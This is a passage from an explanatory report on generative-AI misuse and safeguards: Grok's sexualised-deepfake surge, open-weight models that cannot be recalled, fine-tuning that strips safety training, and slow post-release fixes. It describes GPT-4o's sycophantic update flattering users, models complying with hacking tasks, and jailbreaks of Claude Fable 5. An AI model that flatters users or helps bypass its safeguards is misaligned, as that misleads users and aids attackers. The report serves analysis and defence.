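| Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher | Images from 24 hours on 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | About 6,700 an hour |

CCDH used an AI model to classify its sample and checked the images of children by hand, according to Red Hot Cyber. It found 12,995 sexualised images among the 20,000, and multiplying that share by 4.6 million gives about 3 million. A random sample of this size estimates the share to within about 0.7 percentage points, or some 30,000 images. The estimate for children is less certain because it depends on only 101 images, which scale up to about 23,000, with a plausible range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. Neither range accounts for classification errors.

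The *Times* also used AI models, one to find images of women and one to judge whether they were sexual, and its reporters reviewed a selection. Its total is much lower than CCDH's mainly because it counted only images of women. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH's 3 million included almost two million images of women, close to the *Times*'s 1.8 million, which the newspaper called conservative.

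CCDH did not assess consent. It also did not consider the prompts, so its total includes both edits of real photographs and pictures that Grok invented from a description. Indicator noticed adult performers asking Grok to undress their own pictures for publicity, so some edits were clearly consensual. Later evidence suggests that such requests are uncommon. Fontana and colleagues examined about 50,000 public conversations from February and March 2026 in which Grok made an image. In 1,526 of them, a user explicitly asked for intimate imagery of a real person and got it. Users presented themselves as the person shown in only 57 of those. A request's wording cannot prove or rule out consent, and the proportion may have been different in January.

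Oh also made the most quoted comparison, which Bloomberg published on 7 January. While X was producing 6,700 such images an hour, the five other leading websites "averaged 79". The story doesn't make clear whether that means 79 each or 79 together. heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* gives 79 as the combined figure, which would mean that X produced 85 times as many as all five. If it was 79 each, the five sites produced 395 an hour and X produced 17 times as many. Both ratios probably exaggerate the difference in how many images people made, because users of dedicated undressing tools often keep the results private, where Oh could not count them.

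Oh's figure for X may be too low. She calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, so her figure of 6,700 sexualised images an hour implies about 189,000 images of all kinds a day, while the *Times*'s total works out at about 489,000 a day. Either she measured on a slow day or her method missed much of the output.

### The same ability in more hands

People could already make sexualised fakes without Grok. Dedicated undressing services had millions of users by January 2026, according to Indicator. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. At Oh's rate, Grok's account posted 43,000 sexualised images in less than seven hours, though a still picture is much easier to make than a video.

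The estimates from before and during the surge also point to access. AI Forensics classed about half of Grok's images as showing people in minimal attire around the end of December, and the later estimates range from 41% to 85%. Even a rise from half to 85% would be less than a doubling, while the number of images grew fourteenfold. More people were trying, or the same people were trying more often. (AI Forensics' sample includes the first two days of the surge, so it isn't a pure "before" measurement.)

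However, access was not the only thing that changed in this case. After the reports of May 2025, Grok began answering such requests with "I can't help with that", according to Digital Camera World, so its refusals must have weakened again before January. Indicator cites a CNN report that Musk had complained at a meeting about limits on Grok's image and video generation. Weaker refusals are a failure of safeguards, and they make an attempt more likely to succeed even if access stays the same. The jump after 31 December is better evidence for the effect of access, because the button was already in place by then and the most visible change was that Musk had shown his followers what it could do.

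The Guardian reported that a researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts from X, and nearly three-quarters of them asked for nonconsensual images of real women or minors. Users also coached one another on wording and suggested further changes to pictures Grok had already made. In a private chat, each user would have had to work this out alone.

Other companies' image models could make such pictures too. ChatGPT refused when Bloomberg asked it to put real people into sexualised clothing, but *Wired* found that people had obtained nonconsensual images from both OpenAI's and Google's chatbots. Those chatbots normally answer in private, so there is no comparable count of their images. Their refusals and their lack of a built-in audience may both have limited the number, and it's hard to tell which mattered more.

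### What trust and safety specialists expect

People who work in trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse on online platforms, were already describing lower barriers to misuse before the Grok surge. For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) held five six-hour workshops between March 2024 and January 2025. The 43 participants were specialists from 15 countries who worked in companies, civil society and universities. Each workshop covered one subject: child safety, elections, hate and harassment, scams, or violent extremism. Four of the five researchers work at Google, which hosted the workshops.

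Specialists in all five fields said that generative AI made harmful material faster and easier to produce. For example, a romance scammer who once had time to message only a few people can now supervise chatbots that write to many more, with less effort per attempt. One specialist expected fraud to become so easy that people who had never committed it would be tempted to try. Others noted that a single prompt can produce disinformation in ten languages.

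Easier tools also widen the range of victims. Harassment specialists said that fakes used to target mainly celebrities, partly because they took expertise and time to make, but that teachers and schoolchildren had become targets too. A child safety specialist said that a platform will probably act quickly for Taylor Swift but may not for anyone else.

The consequences vary by field. Platforms find much child abuse material by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of known images, and a newly generated image has no fingerprint to match. One specialist said workloads sometimes grew by a couple of hundred percent a year while resources stagnated. Scam specialists, in contrast, expected an arms race in which both sides automate and neither gains a lasting advantage. Election specialists expected a modest effect because false and misleading material had already overwhelmed their defences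 before generative AI.

The participants also saw benefits for defenders. Models could sort reports, spare moderators from viewing the worst images, and cover languages for which platforms have few human moderators. They could also trace the accounts and payments behind a scam, or help victims through complicated reporting procedures. Kelley and colleagues describe this potential as "largely unrealized", and their workshops ended with an exercise in which participants wrote an optimistic story about AI reducing harm. The participants' complaints about attackers drew more on what they had already seen, but workshops with 43 invited specialists cannot establish how large either effect is.

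### What records of misuse show

In 2024, Nahema Marchal and colleagues, most of them at Google, analysed about 200 incidents of generative AI misuse that the media had reported between January 2023 and March 2024. In most of them, people exploited easily accessible abilities that took little technical skill to use, such as imitating a real person's face or voice, and few incidents involved sophisticated attacks on the models themselves.

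A later count is compatible with this but adds little. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, sorted 133 cases that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures and abuses, received between May and November 2025. He classed 81 of them, or 61%, as misuse. That category covers everything from deepfakes to jailbreaks and employees' unauthorised use of AI, so the count does not show how much skill the misuse took. Both counts also depend on what gets reported, and a viral fake of a politician is more likely to be reported than an attack by a competent hacker who tries to avoid notice.

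AI companies can see some of the misuse that news reports miss, because they can examine the accounts they close. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them, and a ransomware seller who apparently could not have built working software without Claude. That November, it reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 targets, leaving it to do most of the work, and had broken into a small number of them. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that the groups it had caught were mostly adding AI to old methods to work faster. Google had reported much the same in January 2025, but by November it was describing malicious programs that queried a language model while running.

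Marchal and colleagues' finding therefore still seems right about the typical case, though it is a worse guide to the most serious ones. The ransomware seller also used an easily accessible tool, but he got expertise from it, which is much harder to come by than a fake picture.

### Who gains little from easy access

Many people who misuse generative models could have done the same thing with older tools. Suppose 1,000 people each make ten fakes a month with specialist software, for a total of 10,000. An easier tool lets them make twenty each and attracts 100,000 newcomers who make one each. The total rises to 120,000, twelve times what it was, though the experienced users only doubled their output. Easy access can therefore multiply abuse even if most established abusers gain little. But if the task requires knowledge that the newcomers lack and the model can't supply, the newcomers add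 almost nothing and the total only doubles.

In the later data from X, the 1,526 cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed came from 839 people. The 170 repeat users accounted for more than half of the cases, and nine of them accounted for a fifth, about 34 each. People that persistent would probably find another tool if X shut them out, so Grok may add little to the risk they pose. The other 669 people had one case each. An extra step, a fee or a refusal is more likely to stop someone who acts on impulse, and these one-time users still accounted for 44% of the cases.

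Restricting access also affects people who do no harm. The confirmed cases were about 3% of the image conversations in that study, so any general limit on Grok's image tool then would have mainly affected other uses. The 3% isn't comparable with CCDH's 65%, which includes any photorealistic picture of a person in swimwear, whatever the user asked for. Kelley and colleagues warn that a model trained to avoid every topic involving children is useless to child safety teams, who may then turn to less secure open-weight models.

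Wide access helps defenders more against some kinds of harm than others. A bank can use a language model to recognise scam messages, and a volunteer moderator can use one to read threats in a language she doesn't speak. An image editor does much less for someone whose altered photograph is already public. She can ask the platform to remove it, but she can't use the editor to undo what other people have seen or saved.

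## Why models released for download cannot be recalled

In January 2026, X was able to put Grok's image editing behind a paywall and then block some edits, because every request ran on computers the company controlled. The developer of an open-weight model loses that control when it publishes the weights. Anyone can then copy, run and alter the files, and the developer can't recall the copies.

### What a developer gives up

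According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, the developer of a hosted model can do four things that the publisher of weights cannot: control who uses the model, detect and disrupt misuse, improve the safeguards as weaknesses emerge, and withdraw the model.

If someone uses a downloaded model to write extortion letters, the developer never learns about that user. The developer can publish a corrected version, but the user has no reason to install it.

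Very large models are slightly easier to control after release. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, builds on a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. Most people will therefore use such a model through a hosting company, which can keep records and refuse customers. But an attacker can look for a careless host, and an organized group can rent the machines and run the model itself.

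A developer can also delay publishing a model's weights, which is the irreversible step. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the model on 23 October 2026 as a hosted service and promised the weights by 4 November. During an interval like that, a developer can see how people misuse the hosted version and still decide not to publish the weights.

### Copies that outlast a ban

Image models are far smaller, and many run on a home computer. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, found almost 35,000 variants of these models that someone had retrained to depict a particular real person. Most were on Civitai, a website for sharing image models. People had downloaded the variants almost 15 million times since November 2022.

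Of 2,000 variants examined more closely, 96% depicted identifiable women, with no suggestion that the women had consented. The people depicted ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Little-known people can be targeted because making a variant can take as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer.

Hawkins and colleagues worked from names, tags and descriptions, and for ethical reasons they generated no images. Their count of variants therefore doesn't show how many fakes people made. The average variant was downloaded roughly 430 times, and each copy can produce any number of images. The count also leaves out variants that people exchange privately.

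These variants already broke the hosting sites' rules, and Civitai later banned all content depicting real people. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) had counted 33,804 such models on the site. It cites later reports that about 5,000 moved to Hugging Face, another site for sharing models, after the ban. That is roughly one in seven. The ban probably deterred some people who would have acted on impulse, since they now have to search harder, but it had no effect on the copies people had already downloaded.

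### Why a little retraining undoes safety training

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training. Safety training mainly changes how it responds to certain requests and leaves that knowledge in place. Jain and colleagues, quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), found that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) typically adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities that are still there. Because the knowledge is already there, training a model to stop refusing chemistry questions takes very little text compared with the enormous amount needed to teach it chemistry.

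In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, after which it complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Retraining on harmless data also weakened its refusals somewhat, so a business that adapts a model to its own needs can damage the safeguards by accident. GPT-3.5 Turbo was a hosted model, and the researchers retrained it through OpenAI's own service. OpenAI could respond by screening the examples that customers upload, but nobody can screen what people do with weights they have downloaded.

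Researchers have since tried to make safety training harder to remove. One method, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its own internal activity when a harmful topic comes up. But O'Brien and colleagues write that retraining can consistently undo existing defences within several hundred steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. That is tiny compared with the original training.

Several recent models have such weak safeguards that users hardly need to retrain them. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after being asked again a few times. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could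 not finish the hacking test on it. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, helped with attacks without objection when British and American government institutes tested it. Safety training that resists removal would be useful only if publishers first built serious safeguards into their models.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The danger from a model without safeguards depends on what it can do. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far each open-weight model trails closed models by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on a combined index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

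The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out. Several earlier flagship models were roughly two to six months behind at release, including DeepSeek-R1 at 130 days and Kimi K3 at 95 days.

Other measurements mostly give a longer gap. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its general index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also from Epoch AI, gives a gap of six to seven months for hacking, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model. AISI's July estimate for hacking was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be similar overall to GPT-5.2, released the previous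 December.

The estimated gap also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. A likely reason is that developers can tune their models to public tests, or that the questions end up in the training data. If so, some of the shorter estimates understate how far open-weight models lag. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Still, all of these estimates are under a year.

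### What a downloadable rival does to hosted safeguards

A safeguard on a hosted model can only withhold help that people cannot get elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 people want help with an attack that only the newest hosted model can provide, and its safeguards stop 990 of them. A few months later, somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model. If 300 of the 990 have the money and skill to run it, the hosted model's safeguards now stop 690 people instead of 990. The harm prevented probably falls by an even larger proportion, because the people most able to switch are also likely to be the most dangerous.

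Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, is available only to customers Anthropic has approved. Five months later, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares the two models' attacks on simulated corporate networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on a small network, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos came close. Neither got through the most difficult network, though two newer OpenAI models had. Kimi did not refuse any requests, and each successful attack cost about $42.

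With so few attempts, the difference between three successes and two is not meaningful. Nobody was defending the networks, and AISI cautions that the result does not necessarily mean either model could break into a well-defended company. But if the test is a fair comparison, vetting the users of Mythos 5 now does little to limit an attacker who can run Kimi.

The vetting did delay general access to that level of ability. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before everyone has similar tools. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027. Safeguards on a hosted model are therefore useful against capable attackers only for a limited time, though they can remain useful for longer against people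 who would never run a model of their own.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Publishers who cannot rely on safeguards around a model can try to make the model itself less capable of harm. The main approach is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this for biology by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The models had the same design, but their training data was filtered differently. The strict filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. This cut 8.4% of documents from the main phase of training and 9.4% from a shorter final phase. In a gentler version, a classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the final phase and let many back in, so only about 5% of that phase's documents were removed.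 Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The researchers measured the effect with multiple-choice questions about biology that are harmless but related to biological threats. The filtered models scored much lower on these questions but did no worse on unrelated tasks. They also resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over as many as 10,000 steps. That is more than ten times as much retraining as defences added after pre-training had withstood.

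Even 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the text the models were originally trained on, so an attacker with more material could presumably go further. But the attacker would have to find that material first, and someone who can collect that much good material on biological weapons needs less help from the model.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, for example from a search tool. Circuit breaking gave some protection against this, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied information. The models were also small, and even the unfiltered one answered only about half the questions on the original biology test correctly, where guessing would give a quarter. A much larger model might infer some of the filtered-out facts from related ones.

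Moonshot tried filtering on a model near the frontier, but it worked less well. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during post-training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced this ability to security material in general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

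The company then tested two versions of the model in-house on writing working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the core of the Linux operating system. The version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives 33.3% for the model's predecessor, Kimi K3. The removal therefore reduced the gain over Kimi K3 from 57.2 percentage points to 47.7, or by about a sixth. AISI tested the model after this removal, and it still matched Mythos 5.

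Filtering training data may work better for facts than for general skills. The details of growing a particular pathogen appear in relatively few documents, and a model trained on none of them cannot easily fill the gap with general intelligence. Breaking into software, by contrast, mostly takes abilities that any good programmer needs, such as following what a program does step by step, guessing where it goes wrong and testing the guess. A developer cannot remove the texts and exercises that teach those abilities without ruining the model as a programming assistant.

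The comparison is suggestive at best, because the two experiments differ in more than their subject. O'Brien and colleagues filtered training data from the start of pre-training, while Kimi K3.1 Pro was built by further training Kimi K3 and so started with whatever K3 had already learned. A model that had never seen security material might have scored below 81%. The advantage for facts also shrinks once a model can search the web.

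According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it defends the release by saying that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But those models come with filters and account bans, so the comparison leaves out differences in access. Moonshot could argue more convincingly that DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, by Moonshot's own count. If an open-weight model was already slightly better at this, K3.1 Pro adds less risk. AISI, however, calls K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5 on its networks.

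### The case for publishing weights

Supporters of open weights value the permanence that worries security researchers. AISI, which warns about the risks, also writes that people can depend on a downloaded model because its provider cannot change or discontinue it. A hospital can run the model without sending patients' records to anyone else, and a laboratory can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model.

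Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) bases its case for open models on local control. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. Farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, because the model fits on the phone. Mozilla argues that these people could not have rented what they needed from a large company. But both examples involve small, specialised models, which raise few of the concerns that a leading general-purpose model does.

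Low cost is also an argument for large downloadable models. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The lower prices help schools and small companies as well as attackers.

Independent research also depends on open weights, since outsiders can study a model's internal workings only if they have the files. O'Brien and colleagues published their own filtered models for this reason. But researchers can learn only so much from the files. Mozilla found that none of the sixteen notable open-weight releases it examined included the full account of training data that the usual definition of open source requires. Moonshot's announcement of K3.1 Pro didn't include one either, so outsiders cannot easily check what the company removed.

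Others are mainly concerned about power. In *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, Lambert (2026) recommends a 2024 essay by Meta's Mark Zuckerberg as one of the clearest statements of why a company would publish its models. One of Zuckerberg's arguments is that open models keep power from concentrating in a few companies. The vetting schemes for hacking tools support this argument somewhat, because a small firm that fails the vetting has few options other than an open-weight model.

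It is harder to settle whether open weights help defenders more than attackers. Moonshot says they let more organizations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, and that its chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that overstated, because a hospital cannot change tactics in a week as a ransomware group can. Papadatos has the better argument for organizations that are slow to update, including many hospitals, and Delangue has the better one for technology companies with their own security staff.

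## Why developers' fixes arrive after release

A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct it for every user at once. But it first has to learn of a flaw, find its cause and build a fix that doesn't do too much damage of its own, and by then the model has usually been in use for days or months. Some flaws reach the public even though people inside the company had noticed signs of them.

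### An update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users too readily. It endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. One rewarded the model during training for the kinds of answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

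The automated tests before release gave good results, as did an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave a small number of users the new version and looked at how they responded. However, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. It released the model on the basis of the favourable test results despite the testers' concerns, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

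The A/B test was a particularly poor check on this flaw because it measured whether users liked the update, and people often like being agreed with. The update could therefore be expected to do well whether it was better or only more flattering.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Its staff watched how people used the model over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, which is quick, but OpenAI had an earlier version to restore. Restoring it also removed any improvements in the update, and the company still had to build the missing test.

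### What takes time between a flaw and its fix

Sycophancy was easy to discover because it affected ordinary conversations. A jailbreak that works on one request in a million may go unnoticed for months, and a criminal who finds it has good reason to keep it secret. Release greatly speeds up discovery. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that internal and external teams tested Claude Fable 5 for 1,000 hours before its launch. A thousand users can match that total in an hour, although most of them will be less skilled.

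Whoever finds a flaw then has to report it to someone who can act on it. Software companies have long had channels for this, often with rewards, but the equivalents for jailbreaks are newer. Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 only when the model returned in July 2026. The channel runs through HackerOne, a service that passes researchers' findings to companies. Anthropic also announced a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

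The developer next has to decide whether the report describes a real problem, and a false or exaggerated report can take as much work to assess as a true one. Anthropic had to examine the published examples before disputing Pliny the Liberator's claimed jailbreak of Fable 5. It also searched recent usage for signs that anyone had bypassed its safeguards to get dangerous material, and found none, according to SecurityWeek.

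Diagnosis is slow because a model's answers to the same prompt vary. A technique that worked once for an outside researcher may fail the first twenty times the developer tries it, and staff need many runs to learn how often it succeeds and what else it can make the model do.

Building the fix can take even longer. Anthropic says its August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology classifier took several weeks, though the update mainly let harmless questions through. Staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate allowed from blocked content, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful requests.

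A fix also needs retesting, and the easiest retest can mislead. Suppose a new filter lets through 1% of attempts that use the reported wording but 30% of attempts that exploit the same weakness in other words. A team that retests only the reported wording will measure the 1% rate. To find the 30% rate, someone has to write the other wordings. The team must also rerun a large set of harmless requests, because a filter that blocks those has created a new flaw.

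### Correcting a program and correcting a model

Suppose an online shop charges twice for delivery whenever a customer changes address. A programmer can reproduce the error, find the line that adds the charge and correct it. The same steps will then give the right total every time, and an automatic test can warn the programmer if the error comes back. Real repairs are often messier, because security patches can be incomplete and customers may take months to install them, but the mistake is usually in a specific part of the program.

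Developers can rarely trace a flaw in a model to a specific part of it. They can train the model further, but this changes many weights at once and may alter behaviour unrelated to the flaw. With GPT-4o, for example, OpenAI made changes that looked fine separately but combined badly. Alternatively, developers can leave the model unchanged and train a classifier to recognise the problem. That is usually quicker and safer, but anyone who gets past the classifier can still make the model do what it did before.

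Some weaknesses may have no complete fix, such as a filter's inability to tell a harmful request from a legitimate one with the same wording.

### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

In the month before it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards. Within three days of the release, the US government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past them. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

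In the days after Amazon's report, it was unclear why the company had tested the model or when it first told Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* cites a suggestion that the government had asked Amazon for feedback, and reports that calls to Washington came directly before the order against the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with officials that Amazon had found only a narrow bypass.

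On Friday, 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The ban included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's noncitizen employees. A source told *Fortune* that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

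Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. The 19 days included negotiations as well as engineering, so the classifier took at most that long to develop.

The 99% figure applies to one specific technique. That technique exploits the overlap between defensive and offensive security work, since a model has to find a vulnerability before it can repair it. The new classifier does not remove that overlap, which probably explains why, as Anthropic acknowledges, it blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic also expects people to find more jailbreaks and considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to them.

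#### Whether the flaw justified the order

Anthropic's tests suggest that the bypass added almost no risk, because models less capable than Fable 5 could produce the same results. Anthropic found that GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8 also spotted the flaws in Amazon's report. Every model the company tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of an attack.

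Independent specialists reached the same conclusion as Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in it. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read a copy of the research that Anthropic gave her, called the restrictions "heavy handed" and "misguided". She was one of dozens of practitioners who signed an open letter asking the government to "Free Fable". The signatories argued that other commercial and open-source models could reproduce the results. CyberScoop points out that the order did not cover OpenAI's Daybreak, which had similar abilities. Senator Mark Warner, who generally favours closer scrutiny of AI, accepted that such restrictions might sometimes be justified but wanted them to follow clear and consistent rules.

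The government reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too. Given a bypass on the third day, it was reasonable to worry about what might be found next. But the critics have the better case about what Amazon had actually demonstrated. The order came before anyone had published a comparison with other models, which was the most important part of the diagnosis. Withdrawing a model before diagnosis stops all misuse of it, but also takes it away from legitimate users.

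The two episodes give a rough idea of how long different responses take:

| Response | Case | Time taken | What it costs or leaves undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the system prompt | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Less than a day after OpenAI recognised the problem | Reduces the harm without removing it |
| Restoring an earlier version | GPT-4o, April 2025 | About 24 hours | Loses the update's improvements |
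| Suspending the model | Fable 5, June 2026 | The day of the order | Nobody can use the model |
| Training a classifier to block one technique | Fable 5, June 2026 | At most 19 days | More false positives, and the weakness remains |
| Narrowing a classifier that blocks too much | Fable 5's biology filter, August 2026 | 59 days after release | Still blocks professional biology research |

The slowest responses are the ones that try to separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

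### A safeguard that users could not see

Anthropic silently weakened Fable 5's answers to people training advanced language models, but only for about a day. Willison (2026) quotes the company's description of its methods, which included altering the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

People learned of the hidden safeguard from a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, a safety document. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that AI safety experts and supporters of open models began criticising it within hours of the release. By the next day, Anthropic had apologised and decided to make the safeguard visible.

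The company could respond so quickly because the objection was to its own decision, which it could simply reverse. The classifiers behind the safeguard were harder to fix, and Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined them.

### Rating jailbreaks by severity

During the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. The company has since published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

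| Criterion | A jailbreak scores high if |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | It takes even experts well beyond what existing tools can do |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many different targets or tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | Someone with little skill at prompting can turn it into an attack |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

The four scores add up to a provisional level. Staff can't lower that level, but they can raise it, for example if a jailbreak exploits something so basic to the model that a fix will take a long time. For the most severe class, Anthropic says it will begin introducing temporary measures as soon as it confirms the severity.

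If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the assessment ends at CJS-0, whatever the other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to Log4Shell at that time would have been serious, but today it would rate zero because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

By this standard, Amazon's finding would presumably have received a very low rating, if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is correct. That seems sensible, though the company whose model was in dispute wrote the draft. Another drawback is that the baseline moves, since a jailbreak's rating falls when a competitor releases a model that does the same thing without a jailbreak.

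The rating can also rise without any change to the model. A technique scores zero for discoverability while a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, and the score goes up if somebody posts it online. A developer therefore has to reassess old reports as well as new ones.

### How flaws pile up

Developers rarely have only one flaw to deal with. If new flaws arrive at a steady rate and developers fix them at the same rate, the average number open at any time is:

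**open flaws = flaws arriving per day × days to fix**

By Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, the average number of open flaws equals the number that arrive each day multiplied by the number of days each one lasts. Suppose each release brings six new flaws, a release comes every 30 days, and a flaw lasts 60 days from release to fix. Flaws arrive at 6 ÷ 30 = 0.2 a day, so 0.2 × 60 = 12 are open on average. If the company releases a model every 15 days instead, 0.4 flaws arrive each day and 24 are open on average, even though the staff work just as quickly and each release has no more flaws than before. To get back to 12, the staff would have to fix each flaw in 30 days.

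The 60 days include the time before anyone notices the flaw. If discovery takes 30 of them, the developer doesn't know about half of the 12 open flaws. Doubling the speed of everything after discovery would cut the total from 60 days to 45 and the backlog from 12 to nine. Halving the time to discovery as well would cut the backlog to six. Paying outsiders to look for flaws can therefore help as much as hiring more engineers to repair them.

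Fixes that cause new problems also add to the backlog. If one fix in four creates another flaw that also takes 60 days to remove, new flaws appear at a rate of about 0.27 a day instead of 0.2, and the number of open flaws rises from 12 to 16.

The formula assumes that the staff can keep up. If they can close only 0.3 flaws a day while 0.4 arrive, the backlog keeps growing by three every 30 days. They then have to leave some flaws open indefinitely, which is why a severity scale is useful.

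More frequent releases do not have to mean more flaws if each release is smaller. A company that splits the same changes into releases half the size might introduce three flaws per release instead of six, and the backlog would stay at 12. Smaller updates can also be easier to diagnose and reverse. The backlog doubles only if each release changes as much as before.

### Pressure to release

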